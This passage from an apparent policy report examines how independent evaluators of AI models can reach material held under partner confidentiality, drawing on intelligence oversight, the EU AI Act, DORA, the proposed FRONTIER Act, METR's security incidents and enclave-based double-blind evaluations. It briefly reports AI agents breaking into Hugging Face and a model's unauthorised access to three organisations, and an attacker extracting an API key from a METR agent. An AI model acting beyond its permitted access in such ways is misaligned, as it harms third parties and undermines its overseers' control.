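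The *Joint Statement* (2018) from CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence overseer, also says that national oversight can assess only one side of an exchange. Two overseers may still cover the whole exchange if each examines its own side thoroughly under similar rules. But some overseers may review only data about their own country's nationals or residents, so they might not examine a transfer concerning a foreigner. Exchanges among many countries are even harder to oversee, because the weakest overseer limits what the group can guarantee. Intelligence services also share information by telephone and at conferences, which may leave little for any overseer to inspect.

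### What the five proposed

The five signed their statement in Bern on 22 October 2018. At a minimum, they wanted to discuss specific agreements between the services they oversee. They further suggested that overseers share information that the services had already exchanged: "Once data has been exchanged, there is no need for oversight to lag behind."

This argument is persuasive for the message itself. If both services have the message and both overseers may read it, they reveal little that is new to either country by discussing it. The argument is weaker for what happened afterwards. The Norwegian overseer would most need to know about the Danish service's decision to keep the name for ten years, but that decision might appear only in a Danish file that Norway has never received. If Norway had first received the name from a third country, such as the United States, that country might also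 object to the overseers' discussion, even if it had agreed that Norway could send the name to Denmark.

The EOS Committee and the other four proposed to cooperate within limits set by their legislatures, without asking to set aside national secrecy laws. They also wanted common standards for deciding when an exchange is necessary and proportionate. Because services exchange more data than overseers can check item by item, the five recommended reviewing whole systems as well as samples, with better software and more technical staff. They also asked services to consider overseers' needs when building new systems. If GCSB and its partner had done so, the system in New Zealand might have kept a permanent log of every task.

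The statement invited other overseers to join. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner welcomed it, and IPCO's *Strengthening oversight* (2018) said the office intended to contribute. By 2023, eight European overseers, including the British one, were working on joint projects in an Intelligence Oversight Working Group, according to van Eijk (2023). Wider participation suggests interest, but it does not give any of these overseers the legal power to exchange secrets.

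The Five Eyes countries have a similar forum, the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC), where overseers compare methods and explore cooperation. Its members include Horsley's office and the Inspector General of the US Intelligence Community. If Hager is right that the system in New Zealand was American, overseers from both countries involved sat on the council while Horsley investigated the system. Horsley's public report does not mention asking any foreign overseer to examine the partner's side.

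## Laws that could override partner confidentiality

If a statute requires developer A to hand over a document, A must do so even if it promised cloud company B to keep the document secret. Most confidentiality agreements let the recipient disclose what the law requires, usually after warning the party that supplied the information so that it can object. A law that only permits disclosure helps an evaluator much less, because A can keep its promise to B without breaking the law.

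Lawmakers can create the obligation in three ways. They can give a regulator the power to demand information from developers, require developers to admit private evaluators, or require developers to write inspection rights into their contracts with partners.

An inspection clause is the most dependable way to get access to a partner that the law does not regulate. The regulated company may not use the partner's services unless the partner accepts inspection, and the partner accepts because it wants the company's business. A regulator's demand to the company, or a duty on the company to admit an evaluator, gives access only to the company's own files, which may include the partner's technical report, and not to the partner's servers. Lawmakers can give a regulator broader powers, as the US Congress did for the Federal Trade Commission, which used them to get contracts from cloud companies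 as well as AI developers.

The table shows how each approach applies to the invented case in which a full assessment needs twelve items of evidence. The assumption is that secrecy law protects ministry C's data and the server logs containing its officials' requests, but not the adapted weights.

| Legal position | Who sees the evidence | Items visible | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement with A only | E | 5 | Nothing |
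| Regulator can demand information from A | The regulator and any experts it appoints | 7 | B's two reports |
| A must admit evaluators | E | 7 | B's two reports |
| A's contract with B must allow inspection | E, if the clause covers evaluators | 9 | B's two reports, the adapted weights and the filter settings |

### The EU AI Office's powers

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on "general-purpose" AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

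*Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a provider for any information it needs to check whether the provider is obeying the Act. The article makes no exception for information that belongs to someone else, so A would probably have to hand over B's technical report if it was relevant. But the Commission can send the request only to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", which excludes a company that merely hosts the model.

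Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, B could become a provider if it modified the model using more than about a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If A used 3 × 10^26 operations, B would have to use more than 10^26. Adapting a model for one ministry would normally take far less.

The office can test the model itself if documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate serious risks across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, adds model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the draft's broad access powers.

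The regulation also requires providers to remove "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A contract with B could be such a constraint. If B runs the servers, the Commission would order A to provide access to them, and A would need B's help to comply. The regulation imposes no matching duty on B, so A would be wise to negotiate an inspection clause with B before the Commission makes a request.

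Private evaluators could see a partner's secrets by working as the Commission's experts, but the most experienced organisations may have trouble qualifying. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and METR and Apollo Research both have recent agreements with developers. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts with such agreements.

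### The first requests

The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and use its formal powers if discussion is not enough. It soon used those powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

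In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents.

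In the Hugging Face case, the office can use Article 91 to ask OpenAI for everything it holds about the break-in, including anything Hugging Face sent it in confidence. The office cannot use the article to demand Hugging Face's own server logs, because Hugging Face did not provide the model that caused the break-in.

### What the Commission may do with a partner's secrets

The AI Act mostly treats secrecy as a reason to handle information carefully, not to withhold it from the regulator. Under *Article 78*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act must protect the trade secrets of any person or company, including partners such as B. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a general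 pattern in which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality.

The July regulation lets originators object to disclosure when the Commission is considering a fine. A, the party facing the fine, has a right to see the evidence against it, which may include documents from B, the originator. The Commission must tell B that A's side may get access. If B claims that something is confidential and the Commission still intends to disclose it, B has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection with a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the material. The third-party rule gives originators more control, because it lets them refuse disclosure.

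This procedure covers the Commission's own files in formal proceedings. It gives E no right to see anything, but lawmakers could adapt it for evaluators. They would have to choose who rules on B's objections, because neither A nor E is neutral.

### The Code of Practice

Private evaluators have a larger role in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show compliance with the Act. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules for models that could pose "systemic" risks, such as helping with biological attacks or escaping human control.

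Signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate such a model unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal computations, relevant training data and a version with few or no safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. Evaluators who need to see commercial secrets must agree to protect them. When the AI Office published the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) in June, it was still working out what qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators.

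Under the code, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules when they publish. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days after it learns of the findings.

A partner's NDA can still override these commitments. Signatories must send the AI Office any available reports from their outside evaluators, but only as far as "existing confidentiality" obligations allow. If E's report quotes B's account of a filter failure, A could withhold the report because of its promise to B. The AI Office could then demand the report under Article 91, but only if it knew the report existed. The code encourages signatories to make agreements with licensees and companies that modify their models so that they can share information about risks, but it doesn't require those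 agreements to give evaluators access.

### Supplier contracts under the AI Act

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems come closer to requiring inspection clauses. These systems include some AI used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of such a system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this extends the rules to suppliers of tools, services and components.

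Lawmakers strengthened the article in July 2026 by adding AI models to the list of things a supplier might provide. If a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now explain known limitations and give the company targeted access for testing, unless the provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. But the same law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

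Article 25 of the EU AI Act helps the company that builds a product, not an outsider who wants to check it. A hospital software firm could use it to get test results from a model developer and still have to refuse an independent evaluator a copy. The article also does not apply to a general-purpose model unless someone uses the model in a high-risk system.

### Inspection rights in financial contracts

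The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes much further. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, and is meant to stop technology failures from disrupting them. If a bank relies on a technology supplier for a critical or important function, Article 30 requires their contract to give the bank, any outsider it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must cooperate with on-site inspections, and its other contracts may not impede or limit these rights.

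This last requirement addresses the problem that partner NDAs create for evaluators. A supplier that signs DORA's clause with a bank cannot then refuse the auditor access by citing a promise to a software vendor. If an audit would affect the rights of other customers who share the supplier's servers, the law lets the bank and the supplier agree on another form of assurance. Related rules extend inspection rights to important subcontractors, so a supplier cannot avoid inspection by subcontracting the work.

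DORA affects even suppliers that financial regulators do not supervise, because a bank may not lawfully sign a contract without the clause. Contracts alone were not enough for the largest suppliers, because a small bank has little bargaining power against Amazon, and a single failure at Amazon could hit hundreds of banks at once. The law therefore lets European regulators supervise critical suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Several banks can also share one audit of a common supplier, so the supplier does not have to go through the same inspection for each bank.

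A similar law for AI could require developers' contracts with hosts, filter suppliers and companies that adapt their models to give qualified evaluators access. It should also let the evaluator or a regulator invoke that clause directly, because a developer with the sole right to invoke it might never do so. A bank wants its auditor to find a supplier's weaknesses because the bank would suffer from a failure. A developer may be less eager for an evaluator to find that another company's adaptation weakened the model's safeguards, since customers would blame the developer too.

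Lawmakers would also have to deal with contracts that companies have already signed. DORA gave financial companies two years to renegotiate their contracts before it applied.

### The FRONTIER Act

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to give evaluators access. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create one. The bill has Republican and Democratic sponsors, and it went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, the day Jay Obernolte introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

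The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally. It would report at least every six months.

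A very large developer would have to give its verifier unredacted materials, records, systems, staff and any other information "reasonably necessary" for the work. It could impose only narrow confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

The bill does not mention material that a developer holds in confidence for someone else. Its general wording favours disclosure, because B's report is a record in A's possession and a contract does not normally excuse a breach of federal law. A could reply that Congress would have mentioned other companies' secrets if it had meant to require their disclosure, or that the report was not reasonably necessary. Canadian law avoids a similar argument over its intelligence review agency by giving the agency access despite any other statute. Congress could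 avoid this one by adding a phrase such as "including information held in confidence for another person".

The bill also does not require B to open its own servers. If B were itself a very large developer, as some cloud companies probably are, B's own verifier would examine B's framework and models, but A's verifier would still have no right to visit B. The bill lets verifiers hire subcontractors with specialist expertise, but this does not extend the verifiers' access.

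Even so, the bill would make blocked access much easier to detect. The verifier would have to describe any important limit on the information available to it, and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The public version could omit trade secrets or matters of national security, but would have to state what kind of material was missing and why. Federal and participating state officials could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction they thought too broad.

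### Anthropic's draft and the state laws

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and safety advocates considered it weaker than the bill already before Congress. The lack of a licence requirement matters for partner confidentiality because a company such as B has more reason to accept an evaluator whose security and independence a public body has checked than one chosen by A alone.

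California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. It does not require developers to give any outsider access. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the same approach. Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents, but to officials rather than to outside evaluators.

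In California, an AI developer may not use a contract to stop employees who work on serious safety risks from reporting a substantial danger to the authorities. Embedded evaluators employed by METR or Apollo do the same kind of work but are not the developer's employees, so this protection probably does not cover them.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but states could still set conditions for the AI they buy. So California could refuse to buy a system unless the developer and its cloud host agreed to give evaluators access, much as DORA requires banks to demand audit rights.

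### Exceptions in trade secret law

The public-interest exceptions in trade secret law mostly protect disclosure to authorities or the exposure of wrongdoing.

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. A would therefore be safe if the AI Office ordered it to hand over B's training method. Article 5 of the directive, which the AI Act's confidentiality rules cite, also protects people who reveal a secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest. E might rely on Article 5 after finding that B had concealed a dangerous failure. Article 5 would be much harder to use for a routine evaluation, because E asks for documents before it knows whether anything is wrong.

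US law has a similar gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator could use this protection to take evidence of a suspected violation to an official. A developer could not use it to give a partner's files to an evaluator for ordinary safety testing, because the evaluator is a private organisation and nobody suspects a violation.

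A statute that required A to admit E would give both a better defence, since A would be obeying the law and E would have a legal right to what it saw. The FRONTIER Act does not state this defence expressly. It protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, but not from a partner's claim that they misused its secrets. That limit is reasonable for careless or dishonest evaluators, but an honest one might hesitate to open B's report without a clear right to receive it.

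Courts could settle disputes by weighing the need for each document. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 German competition case in which the Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosing trade secrets was suitable, necessary and appropriate. Under such a test, E could argue that only B's training record would show which step weakened the safeguards. B could reply that E needed to know only whether the model still refused dangerous requests, which E could test by querying it.

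### State secrets and foreign partners

Laws that override commercial promises rarely override state secrecy. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and where the Act does apply, Article 78 protects classified information. The EU treaties also let a member state withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. If C is a European defence ministry, the AI Office probably cannot force it to open its logs. A could also refuse to hand over C's secret data much more confidently than it could refuse to hand over B's technical report.

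The FRONTIER Act also accommodates government secrecy. If a developer supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it can postpone the public report on that model until it supplies the model on other terms. It must still send the report to the Commerce Department no later than the confidential release, so at least one part of the government would know about the model. But the bill does not give licensed verifiers security clearances or a right to classified records. It also does not resolve what a verifier should write when the existence of the missing evidence is classified.

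When a partner is foreign, a second country's laws can also apply. In 1987, the US Supreme Court considered a French law that prohibited companies from sending certain documents abroad for use in lawsuits. Two French aircraft makers had cited the law when they were sued over a plane crash in Iowa. The court held that American judges can order disclosure despite a foreign prohibition, although they should take the other country's interests into account. A developer can therefore face penalties in one country for withholding a document and in another for producing it.

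Disclosing classified material to a regulator may lead to prison. Suppose a US agency gives an American developer classified test results, and the EU's AI Office then demands them. The European Commission can threaten the developer with a fine, but it cannot authorise an employee to break American secrecy law. An inspection clause would not help much, because the agency is unlikely to sign one.

The AI Office could ask the US government directly for the information. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if the two sides have agreed on adequate protection. The developer would then not have to choose which law to break, but the United States could refuse.

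## The risks of admitting an evaluator and how to reduce them

Even if a law lets evaluator E read cloud company B's technical report, B can reasonably object that each new recipient might leak the report, lose it to hackers or take what it learned to a rival. A penalty for leaking may make people more careful, but it can't make leaked information secret again.

Two incidents in the spring of 2026 support this objection. Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company data (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor because the attack had put training methods at risk (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). A group of outsiders then reportedly gained access to Anthropic's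 Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group guessed the model's location partly from information hackers had taken from Mercor.

Neither Mercor nor the contractor was an evaluator, but evaluators can also hold secrets from several competing companies. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so one successful attack on METR could harm both. People who review several companies could also pass on knowledge without meaning to, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. For example, an evaluator who has watched one developer solve a training problem might ask the next developer a question that gives away the solution.

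### The RUSI matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to set out which kinds of access create which risks. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 experts who took part included evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers, and some reviewed drafts. Google funded the project.

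The resulting matrix shows how much each type of access contributes to each risk, such as theft of the model or stolen passwords. A "high" rating means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps little.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high if an evaluator can read a model's internals, because someone could copy the weights directly. If the evaluator can only send requests, they rate the risk of theft as medium, since a thief would have to train an imitation on the answers, but they still rate the risk of someone bypassing the model's safeguards as high. Access to training data carries a high risk of what they call capability reconstruction, in which a rival learns enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model.

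The ratings describe how much a type of access would help an attacker, not how often evaluators cause leaks. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. So B could use the matrix to decide which precautions to demand, but it would be weak evidence for refusing E altogether.

The matrix also comes with a list of safeguards, including accounts that expire automatically, hardware security keys, and systems from which nobody can export data. Hurel and colleagues assign each one either to the developer alone or to the developer and evaluator together. They assign none to a cloud host or a government customer, so B and ministry C would have to negotiate their own responsibilities.

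### Which access levels expose a partner's material

The EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels, AL1 to AL3, which they believe correspond to the code's standards of best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Each level combines a type of access to the model with an amount of information about it. The last column of the table applies the levels to the version of developer A's model that B adapted for C.

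| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | Partners' material at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests and answers, with minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model | Fragments of C's data that the model might repeat |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, with substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities | Also B's technical report and details of its filter |
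| AL3 | Full internals, including weights, with comprehensive information | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result | Also the adapted weights and C's tuning data |

Even AL3 access to A's original model would expose little that belongs to B or C. A could therefore give E full access to the original while B allowed only AL1 for the adapted version. The partners could also separate the two parts of a level, for example by letting E examine the adapted model's internals without sharing B's report.

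Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, which rarely require records of everyday use. B's server logs and C's records of what its officials asked therefore do not fit neatly into any level, and the partners would have to agree on them separately.

### METR's precautions

METR has six confidentiality levels, ranging from public to known only to a small group inside the organisation. Describing its security measures as of February 2026, METR says the level appears at the start of channel and document names so that staff don't have to remember it. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's code.

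New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes putting sensitive names in calendar entries, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms. Another is confirming that METR does not have access to something, since a listener could work out the rest by elimination. For example, if E told a journalist that it had no access to C's records, it might reveal that C was a customer.

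### What attackers took from METR in 2026

These precautions did not prevent two security incidents, which METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August.

In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check and left it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often cause heavy use and odd error messages, and the key had no spending limit.

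The stolen key worked only for public models. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so the attacker could not reach any through that account. METR's security consultants confirmed its findings.

The second incident could have been worse for a partner. In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it included some outputs from models that METR classed as sensitive. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

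The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any non-public data. METR had taken the entry point offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and introduced a security review for any app that researchers want to make public. It also tightened its rules on keeping METR passwords and data on personal equipment, added spending alerts where possible, and made its access codes expire sooner.

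Sensitive data ended up in the wrong database, and an outsider, not METR, discovered the flaw. But METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. Limiting each researcher's access worked well in March, because the compromised account had little to steal. The incidents are a good reason for B to ask about E's security before sharing anything, and to share only what E needs.

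### Running a test without handing over the model

For some tests, E does not need to receive the secret material. The parties can use a server with a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which encrypts data in memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of what software it is running.

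The proof depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a short fingerprint of the software, and this fingerprint changes if anyone alters the code. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with the expected one.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a model's owner and an evaluator can use such a machine:

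1. The owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its test questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents and starts the machine. That party can switch it off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Both check the signed fingerprint.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can give the other a mock version of the model or test to practise on.
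5. Both send their code and secret material to the machine through encrypted connections. They can hide parts of the code if a tool confirms that those parts use only approved operations, which cannot send data out.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the test. The machine runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The machine sends the result to the recipients they chose. The parties then shut it down.

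E could use this procedure to answer its main question, which is whether the adapted model still refuses dangerous requests. B could load the original and adapted models, and E could load 1,000 dangerous requests. Suppose the original refuses 980 of them and the adapted model refuses 930. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.9, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Without seeing the weights or any of C's data, E would learn that the adaptation had probably weakened the safeguards.

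E might also have to accept not being able to read the answers, because they could contain fragments of C's data. A program inside the machine would then have to score them, and E couldn't check a strange score by reading the answer that received it.

### Tests on real models

In 2024, Anthropic and the British institute tried an early version with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. OpenMined, the nonprofit that develops the software, describes this in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* as useful practice that protected no real secrets.

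On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, used questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set on harmful content in the local context. In AVERI's test, its own staff decrypted and judged the answers, so they could read what the model wrote while Google protected its weights.

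Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used an enclave for deeper access, examining the internal computations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that encryption added 33–38% to the running time, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use. Most of the extra slowdown arose because the inspection tool forced the machine into a slower mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company that supplied the platform, so they have an interest in its success, but they published the timings behind this explanation.

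Computing cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort, and both would probably take longer with three parties than with two. The largest models would also need many protected machines working together.

### What the parties still have to trust

With an enclave, the parties have to trust fewer people, but they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company. The manufacturer has to keep its signing keys safe and must not conspire with the cloud company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that the cloud company also has to protect the hardware from physical attack.

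The software can have flaws too. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that WhatsApp uses for AI features and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so a dishonest employee at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to load malicious code without changing the fingerprint. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the problems and their fixes.

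In the Gemini test, AVERI had to trust Google a good deal because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and checked the attestation. Google also kept some of its code hidden because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. That seems reasonable for a set of test questions, but a ministry with classified data might want a different company to verify the machine.

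### What an enclave cannot show

An enclave can run only tests that someone has thought of, on material that someone has loaded. An evaluator who relies on it alone cannot interview the engineer who chose the tuning data or notice that a manager avoids a question. E could run a program to search B's report on a filter failure for certain words, but to understand why the filter failed, E would probably have to read the report and question its author. B could let E do this in a supervised room and forbid copying, which would limit leaks but not stop E from remembering what it read.

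An enclave also cannot reveal a system that everyone has forgotten. New Zealand's GCSB could not have loaded records from the foreign surveillance system in its own building, because its leaders did not know the system existed. E would have the same problem if B had quietly installed a second filter for C.

E also needs to know that it is testing the model C's officials use. The attestation can confirm which weights the machine ran, but B could have loaded an earlier, safer version by mistake or on purpose. To rule this out, E would need a reliable fingerprint of the weights on C's live system, which B or C would have to provide.

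### Why a safer test still needs consent

These methods weaken the security argument for refusing E, but how much depends on the evidence E wants. If E wants only a refusal rate from a well-checked enclave, B can no longer object that E might leak the weights, because E never receives them. To refuse, B would need to identify a remaining weakness in the machine or give another reason. If E wants to read reports or interview staff, B's concern about leaks is stronger, though good security at E and supervised reading can reduce it.

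None of this gives A permission to use a partner's information. If A loaded its sample of C's data into an enclave without asking C, it could breach the limits on use in their agreement even if no human read the data. The third-party rule restricts intelligence services in the same way.

B would have to approve the test and supply the adapted weights and server logs. It might refuse for reasons unrelated to security, such as fear that E will find its adaptation at fault. E therefore still needs B's consent, and C's if the test uses C's data, unless a law overrides their refusal or they have already consented in their contracts with A.

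## Which intelligence solutions would work for AI

Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden let overseers see intelligence from a foreign partner without that partner's consent, because they treat the overseer as part of the state that received it. An AI developer might get a similar result by contract if its partners, such as a cloud company and a ministry, agreed in advance that an independent evaluator may see what they share with the developer.

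### The argument from analogy

The case for copying the intelligence solution runs as follows:

1. A partner's real interest in a confidentiality agreement is that its information stays protected.
2. An evaluator who owes the same secrecy as the developer leaves the information protected.
3. The partner gains enough from working with the developer to accept such an evaluator.
4. So developers and their partners can name evaluators as authorised recipients in their contracts.

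The first premise is incomplete, because partners also care about what an evaluator concludes. The United States did not consent when the German government asked to show the NSA's search terms to a committee investigating the NSA. B may similarly fear a finding that its adaptation weakened A's safeguards. E could publish that finding without revealing B's secrets, and B could still lose customers.

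Companies show confidential material to people who may judge them harshly. Brundage and colleagues mention financial auditors, possible buyers of the company, testing laboratories, and penetration testers, who try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A possible buyer may also be a rival. But the company usually gets something in return, such as a sale or a clean audit opinion, whereas B would open its files for an evaluation that mainly benefits A and the public.

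A private evaluator's confidentiality agreement may protect secrets less well than an intelligence overseer's duty of secrecy, even if both cover the same information. A member of the Belgian oversight committee who reveals a secret commits a crime, while a private evaluator mostly risks a lawsuit. Suppose a leak cost a developer $500 million and the evaluator responsible had only $20 million. The developer could recover at most 4% of its loss from the evaluator. Many evaluators are small, and METR depends on donations.

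An overseer works for one state, while evaluators such as METR work with several rival developers. METR also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so B might worry about regulators as well as competitors. Even a careful evaluator could leak information, and METR (2026) described its two security incidents that year as near misses.

A usually chooses E, which gives B another reason for caution. An evaluator that hopes A will invite it back might blame B for a fault that A and B share. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not remove.

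The third premise is fairly strong for commercial partners. Amazon, for example, is unlikely to give up Anthropic's business over an inspection clause. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company strongly supports embedded evaluators, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). This is only weak evidence that Microsoft would open its own records, because those evaluators would work inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

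A commercial partner also has fewer ways to retaliate than a foreign intelligence service, which can withhold a report without telling anyone. If B has contracted to supply a certain amount of computing power, it cannot supply only half without being noticed.

But enforceable contracts also make it harder for A to admit E. Many intelligence agreements are not legally binding, so when an agreement does not mention overseers, a state can decide that they are not "third parties". A cannot do this with an NDA that lists everyone who may receive the information, because B could ask a court to stop the disclosure or award damages. So the approach works only for new contracts and for old ones that B agrees to change.

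The third premise is much weaker for C. A ministry may be able to find another supplier, and its officials cannot use a contract to set aside secrecy law. They could name a government institute with cleared staff, but probably not a private evaluator without clearance.

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the parties can name evaluators in a contract. The developer must also want to include that clause. Unlike an intelligence service, which does not write the statute that governs its overseer, a developer negotiates its own contracts and can choose partners that help it avoid scrutiny. For example, it could buy its safety filter from a supplier that refuses all inspections, then truthfully tell the evaluator that it has no filter logs.

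Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy by asking evaluators to confirm or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. If A claims that the system C uses refuses dangerous requests, E can decline to confirm this until A produces evidence from B. A could then narrow the claim to its original model, which would at least be honest, but readers would have to notice the narrower wording. The method also requires developers to make precise claims, and Cotra argues that they rarely do.

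The analogy therefore supports naming evaluators in future contracts with companies like B, provided that someone other than A sets the standard evaluators must meet. It is much less useful for C.

### Five solutions for A, B, C and E

States have used several other ways to get information past the third-party rule, and each has a counterpart in AI. The table applies them to the invented case with twelve items of evidence, five of which A can share without anyone's consent. As before, the assumption is that secrecy law protects C's data and the server logs, but not the adapted weights.

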